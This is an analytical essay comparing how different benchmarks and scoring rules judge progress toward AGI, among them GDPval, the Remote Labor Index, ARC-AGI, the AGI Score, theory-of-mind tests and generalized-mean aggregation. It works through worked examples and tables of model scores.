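An expert took 404 minutes on average to complete a task, and checking a model's output took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If the expert tries GPT-5 first, checks its output, and redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 works about 90 times faster than the expert, but using it this way makes the expert only 1.12 times faster. An expert using GPT-4o would have lost time.

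With GPT-5.5's 84.9% and the other numbers unchanged, the same formula gives about 175 minutes, less than half the expert's time. Even with a model that never lost, the task would take 113 minutes, nearly all of them spent on checking. The formula is crude. It favors the AI by assuming that a professional always notices bad work and by ignoring the harm from a catastrophic mistake that nobody catches. But it also overstates the time needed by assuming that the professional starts from scratch after a failure, when many would just repair the AI's draft.

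### What GDPval leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues describe GDPval as a first selection of knowledge work. It has no physical tasks, so its nursing tasks involve documents such as care plans, not patients. It also leaves out work that involves talking to other people, using a company's own software, handling personal data, or relying on knowledge that professionals have but rarely write down. The graded subset covers 26 of the 41 general work activities in O*NET, but only 208 of 1,470 more specific tasks.

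Every task is a single request with all the context supplied, and the model gets no feedback on a draft. OpenAI notes that a lawyer, by contrast, may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write. To test the effect of giving less context, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where in the files to find a number or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

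On the other hand, the graders rated 89% of the original requests as about as clear and detailed as real ones. The requests may be a fair sample of what a manager sends once everyone knows what needs doing. GDPval doesn't test the work of figuring that out, which in some jobs is most of the difficulty. A consultant who always made excellent slides on the topic she was given would do well on GDPval, but her career would suffer if she never found out what her clients were worried about.

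### The Remote Labor Index

A month after GDPval, a second test of paid work gave a completely different result. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, and the data company Scale AI bought finished projects from freelancers and had AI agents redo them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took over 100 hours.

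One project is to redesign a client's engagement ring, replacing the emerald-cut stone with a marquise-cut one, and deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Others involve architecture, animated advertisements, sound editing, video games and data analysis. Three reviewers decide by majority whether the AI's work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

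The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 passed on four (1.7%). Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The reviewers found poor quality in 46% of the AI products, missing pieces in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%, with some products in more than one category. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes. In other projects, a house changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next, or a floor plan didn't match the client's sketch.

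Mazeika and colleagues report that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher rate doesn't show that their reviewers were more reliable. Two reviewers who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because nearly all of their verdicts would be failures. The examples are better evidence that the low scores are right, since it takes no expertise to see that an 8-second video is too short.

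Scores on this test stayed low for longer than scores on GDPval, then rose very fast. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had earlier reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that testers finished before the American government restricted access to the model. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), citing Anthropic's published comparisons, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. The rise since 2025 comes partly from better software around the models and larger budgets per project, as well as from better models.

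### Why the two tests disagree

The same model, GPT-5.5, produced work as good as an expert's on 84.9% of GDPval tasks and on 6.3% of freelance projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations wrote them from their own work | Mostly past projects that freelancers sold to the researchers |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours (graded subset) | 11.5 hours |
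| Common products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, designs, video, audio, web applications |
| Graders' question | Which of two unlabelled products is better? | Would a client accept the AI's product as at least as good as the freelancer's? |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The greater length of the freelance projects can't explain much of the gap. Length may matter within office work, since models did best on GDPval tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the Center for AI Safety found that on its own projects, the models' success rate was flat, or rose slightly, as the human working time increased. Models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, while current models finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours.

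A stricter pass rule doesn't explain the gap either, since both tests ask for work at least as good as a professional's. Reviewers of the freelance projects know which product is the human's and treat it as the standard, whereas GDPval's graders can rate the expert's product below the AI's. This probably lowers the AI's score on the freelance projects somewhat, but it can't explain why GPT-5 passed only four of 240 when GDPval's graders found most of its losing products acceptable.

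The more important difference is the kind of work. GDPval includes film editors and audio technicians, but most of its 44 occupations produce text, tables and slides, which language models do best. Mazeika and colleagues sampled more widely because they thought earlier tests had concentrated on software, research and writing. Agents did much better on the projects that resembled GDPval's, even in 2025. Their few successes were mostly in audio and image work, writing, and collecting web data, and they also wrote good code for interactive charts.

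The failures came mostly from projects where the worker has to look at or listen to the product to know whether it is right. An agent can check a report by rereading it, but to check a building design it has to open the 3D model, turn it around and notice that a wall is in the wrong place. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The black squares in GPT-5's GDPval work are a milder example of the same problem, since the model could have seen them if it had looked at its own pages.

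AI graders have this weakness too. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of the projects, nearly three times the rate from human graders, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

Neither sample represents the whole economy. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, after Mazeika and colleagues removed work that involves clients, physical labour or long waits for results. They also removed back-end programming, because reviewers couldn't easily judge it on their web platform. Leaving out programming probably lowers the score, since it is one of the things AI does best. GDPval chose occupations by total wages, which fits the charter's "economically valuable" better. The RLI's freelance projects are a tougher test of "highly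 autonomous", because an agent has to carry them through to a finished product in unfamiliar software.

Both tests also leave out the work of agreeing with the client what to make. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They conclude that even high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

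Researchers have since tried to test models on work closer to an actual job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the regular work of their own research institute, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather the context themselves. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. Partial marks can make a model look closer to doing the job than it is. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the marks but passed only 45.9% of the tasks.

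## The verdicts side by side, and which abilities each test counts

Here are the ratings and scores for five OpenAI models, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

| Model | Label in *Sparks* or *Levels of AGI* | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | AGI Score | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | "Early" AGI (*Sparks*); Emerging AGI (*Levels*, for ChatGPT) | near 0% | | | 27% | |
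| GPT-4o | | 5% | | | | 12.5% |
| o3 | | 53% | 2.9% | | | |
| GPT-5 | | 65.7% | about 10% | | 57% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 95.0% | 85.0% | 0.43% | | 84.9% |

The o3 scores, from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), are for the released model at its medium setting. GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-1 comes from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. GPT-5.5's GDPval figure includes ties, but the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 may not. An empty cell doesn't always mean nobody ran the test.

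Wherever a column has more than one number, the newer model has the higher score. The tests rank these models in the same order but differ on how close any of them is to AGI. GPT-5 was about two-thirds of the way to AGI by its ARC-AGI-1 score but had hardly started by its ARC-AGI-2 score. Its 39.0% on GDPval is better than it looks, because 50% would put it level with professionals.

The gaps matter most in the AGI Score column. Hendrycks and colleagues have graded only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the column ends just before the ARC-AGI-2 score rose from about 10% to 85.0% and the GDPval score more than doubled. A model could make both gains and still forget everything between sessions, so we can't assume that its AGI Score rose as steeply.

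Both labels date from 2023, so the table doesn't show whether the Microsoft researchers would have dropped the word "early" for GPT-5. GPT-4 has no GDPval score, so we don't know how often the model they called an early AGI would have matched a professional. GPT-4o scored 12.5%, and it would be surprising if GPT-4 had done much better. The table has only one ARC-AGI-3 entry, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5 at that kind of task.

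### What is in each battery

Much of the disagreement comes from what the testers chose to test.

| | *Sparks* demonstrations | ARC-AGI | AGI Score | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | Yes, in many subjects | Kept to a minimum | 10 points | Needed, but not scored separately |
| Unfamiliar problems | Some invented requests | The whole test | 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning | Few, since experts drew on their ordinary work |
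| Memory across sessions | Noted as missing | No | 10 points | No |
| Sight and hearing | No, the model was text-only | Coloured grids, no sound | 20 points, plus 8 within working memory | In some tasks, and graders see the layout |
| Speed | No | Version 3 counts moves, not time | 10 points | Reported separately |
| Professional know-how | Some, such as law and medicine | No | Left out | The whole test |

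*Levels of AGI* has no column because it names no tasks. Of the others, ARC-AGI and GDPval have the least in common. ARC-AGI tests working out rules for coloured squares, while GDPval tests work such as writing care plans and legal briefs. GPT-5.5's similar scores, 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 84.9% on GDPval, are therefore a coincidence.

Two tests can also share a heading without testing the same ability. All three versions of ARC-AGI are meant to test how a system handles the unfamiliar, but ARC Prize says in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that the first two measured "passive fluid intelligence", while the third requires a system to adapt inside an interactive environment. Models that do well on the first two can do very poorly on the third. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on version 1, 81.7% on version 2 and 2.55%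 on version 3. Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 88.5%, 61.8% and 0.17%.

### How GPT-5 gets 90%

Hendrycks and colleagues published the points for each ability, so anyone can rescore the models on a different set of abilities. If a tester counts only general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-4 has 8 + 6 + 4 + 0 = 18 points out of 40, or 45%, and GPT-5 has 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 = 36, or 90%.

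| What counts | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities | 100 | 27% | 57% |
| All except long-term memory storage | 90 | 30% | 63% |
| All except the 28 points for sight and sound | 72 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning | 40 | 45% | 90% |
| The other six abilities | 60 | 15% | 35% |

All five rows use the same model answers and grades. The four abilities that give GPT-5 its 90% are roughly what schools examine, so someone who knew the model from its exam results could reasonably think it was nearly an AGI. GPT-5 scores about twice as high as GPT-4 on either battery, so both show similar progress, but they give different estimates of how much was left to do.

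Leaving out any one weakness makes little difference. GPT-5's inability to remember things from one day to the next accounts for only 10 of the 43 points it lacks. Working memory and the retrieval of stored facts account for 6 each, so the three memory abilities together make up about half of the shortfall. Sight and hearing together account for another 10.

GPT-5 loses seven points on speed, even though it can write a page in seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues divide speed into ten tasks worth a point each, and GPT-5 passes only reading, writing and arithmetic. The others include scanning for a target, reacting to a colour and moving a mouse pointer. The researchers explain that several of these tasks need sight or hearing, and GPT-5 processes images and sound slowly. So a tester who thinks perception shouldn't count would have to remove some of the speed points too.

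### Should memory, perception and knowledge count?

One reason to count memory is that a system without it has to learn its context again in every interaction, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. But a person who can no longer form new memories after a brain injury may still reason well, and we wouldn't say they had stopped being generally intelligent. They would, however, struggle to hold down most jobs or learn a trade.

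That reply seems decisive if you accept the testers' own definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the ability to do most economically valuable work, and ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can. Neither is possible for a system that keeps no memory between sessions. GDPval and ARC-AGI don't test that kind of memory because of how their tasks work, and their designers don't argue that it is irrelevant. People still disagree about whether notes and long contexts are an acceptable substitute.

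Giving a model a record of its history doesn't seem to make a memory test equivalent to the human one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) describes a game in which models and people had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes they knew were empty. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version when the boxes appeared as a picture. People found it hard to remember the state of the game, but the models used it badly even though they could see it. The evidence is limited because the game covers minutes rather than days.

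Perception is a harder case because a well-educated blind person has general intelligence but would get none of the ten points for visual processing. That is a good reason not to require sight by definition, but there is a practical reason to include it in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues say that weak visual reasoning limits what AI agents can do in complex software. The freelance projects support this, since agents often missed visible defects and hadn't found other ways to catch them, as blind professionals usually have.

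Haznitrama and colleagues also show how much a test's format can affect the result. They used Raven's matrices, pattern puzzles worth four of the AGI Score's reasoning points, in pictures and in a text version made of letters and symbols. In an earlier study, people averaged about 81% on the pictures. Nine volunteers averaged 43% to 44% on the text version, depending on whether they had answers to choose from, while GPT-5 scored 54% and 60.5% under the same two conditions. On all three tests in the study, models did better with text than with images, and the best models matched or beat people on the text versions. The samples of people were tiny, and the text puzzles were probably harder for anyone who thinks in shapes. Still, a text-only battery would have put GPT-5 ahead of the volunteers on a standard measure of human reasoning.

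The testers disagree most about whether to count knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues include it because a well-educated adult has it. Chollet thinks that developers can increase a model's knowledge by adding training data, so ARC-AGI assumes only the kind that, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, children typically acquire before the age of four. He is right that knowledge tests make AI models look more capable than they are. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science, the best model scores 94.6%, experts in the field score about 81%, and capable generalists score 22%, which is slightly worse than guessing. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), published by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, reports these figures and places AI models and groups of people on common scales. On its scale for scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 is above every group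 of people. Judged on that scale alone, AGI would have arrived in 2023, which is a reason to distrust a test that measures only scientific knowledge.

But most of what adults do well depends on knowledge, so a test that leaves it out misses a lot. Knowledge also includes knowing what you don't know. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that GPT-5.5 recalled more facts than any rival on a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, getting 57% correct. But of the questions it failed to get right, it gave a plainly wrong answer to about 86%, rather than a partly right one or an admission that it didn't know. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figure was 36%. On an index that penalises confident mistakes, GPT-5.5 came third. The AGI Score rates general knowledge and avoiding made-up facts separately. GPT-5 gets nine points out of ten for the first and none out of four for the second, so a tester who counted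 only general knowledge would greatly overrate it.

GDPval counts professional know-how and the AGI Score doesn't, because of how each is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues say that economic value is the wrong measure, because the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all work better and more cheaply than people. The iPhone example is a fair objection to defining AGI by profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once did with a threshold of $100 billion. It is a weaker objection to GDPval, which tests whether a system can do the work of 44 occupations, because a phone can't do that work.

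### Do scores on different tests rise together?

The choice of tasks would matter less if one general ability lay behind an AI model's performance on all of them. Testers could then choose different tasks and still get much the same answer, just as a teacher can set any of several exam papers and expect the same students to do best.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for such an ability using the psychologists' methods. They took results for 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face, removed near-duplicates, and compared the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One common factor explained 66% of the variation in scores, also more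 than in people.

Other researchers have found the same pattern with different data. Haznitrama and colleagues, using 156 models and 10 benchmarks, put the common factor's share at 75%, below Krakauer's 90%. The research group Epoch AI combined 39 benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and found about half. The share depends on which tests and models are analysed, and researchers disagree even on the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, which *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The factors were related, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

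There is good evidence that a model that does well on one ordinary benchmark will do well on others, but some of this correlation comes from release dates. Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark correlations* that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Krakauer found that release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on individual benchmarks, though it doesn't explain away the common factor.

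More seriously, these studies mostly cover the abilities on which GPT-5 already scored 90%. Ilić and Gignac had no spatial tests, which they say may have inflated their common factor, so they declined to call it artificial general intelligence. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on picture versions of Raven's matrices correlated strongly with scores on ARC-AGI-2 (0.87, from only six models) but hardly at all with the average of 11 standard benchmarks (0.09). This is thin evidence, but it suggests that a model can do poorly on visual puzzles while doing well elsewhere.

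Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. Models may have a single underlying ability that raises performance on everything when it improves, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the second because a smaller factor in its data distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were unusually good at acting as agents and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

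A test unlike anything in training could help distinguish between the two explanations, and ARC-AGI-3 is perhaps the closest to that. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, but scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. That fits the second explanation better. However, Epoch AI also notes that benchmarks that the best models fail attract more attention, so ARC-AGI-3 may be unrepresentative.

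Even a perfect correlation between tests would not settle the argument about AGI. Suppose that three models score 20%, 50% and 80% on a vocabulary test and 1%, 2% and 3% on a memory test. The correlation between the tests is exactly 1, yet all three models do very badly on memory. A correlation depends on how models differ from one another, not on how far they all are from human performance. If every model scores zero on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did on long-term memory storage, that test drops out of the analysis. Ilić and Gignac use "general" in this purely statistical sense. People of low and high ability show the same pattern of correlations, so a weak model can be as "general" as a strong one.

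A single scale fails when it has to include people as well as models. Most people score near the top on puzzles like ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab could fit everyone on one scale only after dropping eight benchmarks that people find easy. With those restored, it needed four scales: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. ARC-AGI helps define the first, and the Remote Labor Index helps define the third.

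The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, so its results depend on assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Six of its ten runs put the best models of August 2026 above the average person on abstract puzzles and four put them below, although both groups fitted the scores equally well.

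## Pass marks, comparison groups and averages

Testers who agree on which ability to test can still disagree about whether a model has it. In 2023 Bubeck looked for impressive answers in conversation with GPT-4, found them, and said he could not tell its theory of mind from an adult's. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same model zero points out of two. They measure how often a model is right, and give it no points unless it matches the human level of over 85% on both FANToM and ToMBench. FANToM consists of questions about conversations in which some characters miss part of what the others say, and ToMBench covers eight kinds of theory of mind task. GPT-4 could therefore have answered most of the questions correctly and still scored zero.

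### One success or many

Psychologists test children's theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look. In another, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate.

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski gave stories like these to language models and concluded that the best, a version of GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-olds. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) then rewrote the popcorn story so that Sam had good reason to know what was in the bag. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the label.

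| What Ullman changed | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right, such as 5 × 5, but fails completely on 213 × 261, it scores above 99%, yet it has probably memorised the easy answers instead of learning to multiply. By this reasoning, even Hendrycks and colleagues' pass marks may be too lenient, because a model could score 90% overall while getting every story with a transparent container wrong.

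A single failure can also mislead. Ullman first reported that with the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 also got a second question wrong, about which food Sam was delighted to have found. He later traced that error to an accidental double space in his prompt. With a single space, the model correctly favoured popcorn. If one stray space can change the answer, one wrong answer is not much better evidence than one right answer, and the tester has to try many versions of the prompt.

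Researchers who did this with GPT-4 got mixed results. In *ToMChallenges* (2023), its accuracy on Sally-Anne stories ranged from 84% to 100%, depending only on the format of the question. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and the Chinese reasoning model R1 were perfect on an exact copy of the Sally-Anne plot but did far worse on randomly generated stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the same generator. When Kosinski tested GPT-4 on forty specially written stories, it solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The review also cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony, but warns that the model had probably seen those older tests in training.

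Newer models are much harder to fool. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, because his originals might by then have been in the training data. Four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude, scored between 64% and 71%, while Claude with its reasoning switched off scored 50%. The reasoning models lost most of their marks on two of the seven alterations, one with transparent containers and one with an object on top of a container instead of inside it.

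In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But Adu would see the flower on the suitcase as soon as he came in. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail here because they can't picture the scene. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) had similarly concluded, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, that models given the transparent containers often missed the inference that someone who sees such a container knows what is in it. If these explanations are right, the models may understand beliefs well enough but be weak on what people can see. Some people might also say "the chest", because Adu would head there first, but de Haan and colleagues gave the new stories only to models.

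They also disagree with Ullman about what the early failures meant. They think the older models already had most of the skill, but odd wording threw them off. On this view, training in reasoning made the models more likely to find a line of thought they could already follow. If so, both verdicts on GPT-4 were partly right, because Bubeck described its best performance and Hendrycks and colleagues described its usual one. Usual performance matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a model.

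GPT-5 gets both points for theory of mind, and some evidence supports that. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was almost perfect on a false-belief test with coloured containers, where GPT-4o was erratic. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of theory of mind task, and GPT-5.1 scored above 80% overall. Most questions of the older kinds had become easy, but the median accuracy on questions about what another person can perceive was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The 22 models included some from 2023, and the researchers asked for the answer letter alone, which may have lowered the scores of models that do better when they write out their working.

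FANToM scores vary widely depending on how the tester counts correct answers. In the results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question of the relevant type about it. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of six independent questions would get all six right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). On the strictest version, GPT-4o scored 11.1% and o1-preview, the best model listed, scored 44.4%. Scoring each question separately is more lenient, but *Jev-ToM* (2026) still reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, a later OpenAI model, got 77.4% of the questions about who knows what and only 24.2% of those about beliefs. The much older GPT-3.5 did better on both, so the setup may explain part of Luna's result. Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify which scoring method their 87.5% pass mark refers to, so GPT-5's two points are hard to check.

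### Which people

A pass mark at "the human level" also depends on which humans the testers have in mind, and the tests differ widely on this.

| Test | Comparison group | What a model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent level | Adults who have the skill in question | Their median |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers | Every private puzzle, since the two solved them all between them |
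| ARC-AGI-2 | Members of the public, two to ten per puzzle | Every puzzle, since at least two people solved each one |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 500 members of the public | The median number of moves among those who finished the level |
| AGI Score | Well-educated adults | A "highly proficient" one, on all ten abilities |
| GDPval | Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience | The finished work of one of them |

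The *Sparks* paper has no row because most of its demonstrations involved no comparison group.

*ARC Prize 2025* describes the ARC puzzles as easy for people. The two testers of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and people had solved every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. But a group can solve every puzzle even if most of its members would fail some of them. If only 30% of people can solve a certain puzzle and ten try it, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

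*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well individual people do on ARC-AGI-1. The study recruited 1,729 people online and gave each of them five of the 800 public puzzles, with three attempts at each. The average score was 76.2% on the 400 training puzzles and 64.2% on the 400 harder evaluation puzzles. Many people dropped out partway, so LeGris and colleagues recalculated the averages as if the dropouts would have failed all their remaining puzzles, and again as if they would have solved them all. The averages ranged from 73.3% to 77.2% on the training puzzles and from 55.9% to 68.9% on the evaluation puzzles. All but ten of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person, although only about ten to twelve people tried each.

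In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1, well below the 100% that people reach collectively but slightly above the 60.2% that people in H-ARC averaged on the evaluation puzzles. The H-ARC average allows two attempts, as ARC Prize does for models. The comparison is still rough, because GPT-5 and the H-ARC participants were given different puzzles, and online workers who earn $10 for half an hour may not try their hardest. A sixth of those who took the evaluation puzzles solved none.

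The ARC-AGI-3 baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the testers who finished it. ARC Prize did not select its testers for puzzle ability, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. But because the median excludes anyone who gave up on the level, the baseline represents one fairly good player. If ten people try a level and five finish it, the median finisher is the third best of the ten. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels, so on most levels it beat a player who was at least average and probably better.

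Hendrycks and colleagues say the AGI Score tests what well-educated people can often do, not the combined knowledge of all such people. That rules out the kind of group score behind ARC-AGI's 100%. They say a full score represents someone who has mastered everything on the test, which is more than having a college degree. Their paper scores two models and no people, so a typical adult's score is unknown, but it would almost certainly be below 100%.

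Full marks for induction require a score at the 90th percentile or above on Raven's matrices, which by definition only one person in ten achieves. Someone between the 50th and 90th percentiles in both formats gets two points out of four, the same as GPT-5. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and geometry and some multivariable calculus. A successful lawyer who last did mathematics at school might earn five points out of ten, half of GPT-5's total. One of the memory tasks is to recall a phone number from two days earlier, which many adults would fail to do.

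If a typical well-educated adult scored, say, 75%, GPT-5's 57% would be about three-quarters of the adult's score. But a single total would not show that the adult lost points for not knowing calculus, while the model lost them for having no lasting memory.

GDPval has the most demanding comparison group. A randomly chosen member of the public would lose nearly every comparison with an experienced lawyer or film editor. People with 14 years' experience are probably also better than the median member of their occupation, which is roughly the group that *Levels of AGI* uses for its Competent level. A model that ties with GDPval's experts may therefore be well above Competent on those tasks, but to be Competent AGI it would have to meet the Competent standard on most cognitive tasks.

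### How to combine the scores

Testers who agree on the abilities, the pass marks and the comparison group still have to combine ten results into one. The AGI Score uses the arithmetic mean, which here is the same as adding up the points. As fractions of full marks, GPT-5's ten scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. They add up to 5.7, and dividing by ten gives 57%.

The arithmetic mean lets a strength make up fully for a weakness. A system that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another gets 50%, the same as a system with 50% on both. A tester who thinks the uneven system is worse can use a generalized mean, which raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results, and then reverses the power:

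generalized mean = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. When *p* is one half, the formula averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. The even system still gets 50%, but the uneven one gets 40%. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score, which is 10% for the uneven system.

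For GPT-5, the square roots of the ten scores are about 0.95, 1, 1, 0.84, 0.63, 0, 0.63, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.55. They add up to 7.0, so their average is 0.70, and 0.70 squared is 49%. For GPT-4, the square roots add up to 3.93, and the same calculation gives 15%. The lowest score is 0% for both models, because neither has any long-term memory storage.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati of the Saudi university KAUST, averages the generalized mean over values of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a single value. At *p* = 0 the formula above would require dividing by zero, so the paper uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At *p* = −1 the generalized mean is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest scores. A single zero would make the result zero whenever *p* is zero or below, so Fourati replaces every zero with one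 millionth.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% |
| Generalized mean, *p* = ½ | 15% | 49% |
| Coherence-based measure | 7% | 24% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |

Fourati started from the first published scores, which gave GPT-5 58%, so his figures differ slightly from those calculated with the current scores. These rules all use the same test results, but depending on the rule, GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI, a quarter of the way there, or at zero.

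The coherence-based measure is very sensitive to GPT-5's single zero, for memory storage. Fourati imagines a successor whose memory storage rises from 0% to 30% while everything else stays the same. On the current scores, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, but his measure would rise from about 23% to about 54%. He describes his floor of one millionth as too small to affect the scores, but with a floor of one hundredth, GPT-5 would get about 36%. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to distinguish a millionth of human ability from a hundredth, so the 24% depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

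Scores also depend on how finely the test divides the abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated storing and retrieving memories as one ability, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on it, and its lowest score would have been 20% instead of zero. Dividing the abilities further has the opposite effect. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but zero on the card-sorting part. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of the parts would cut that 70% to 19%, or to 5% if all the parts counted equally.

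As evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that its 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean's 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another setting. This evidence is weak because GPT-5's 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 would favour the arithmetic mean by the same reasoning, and there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated tests to agree.

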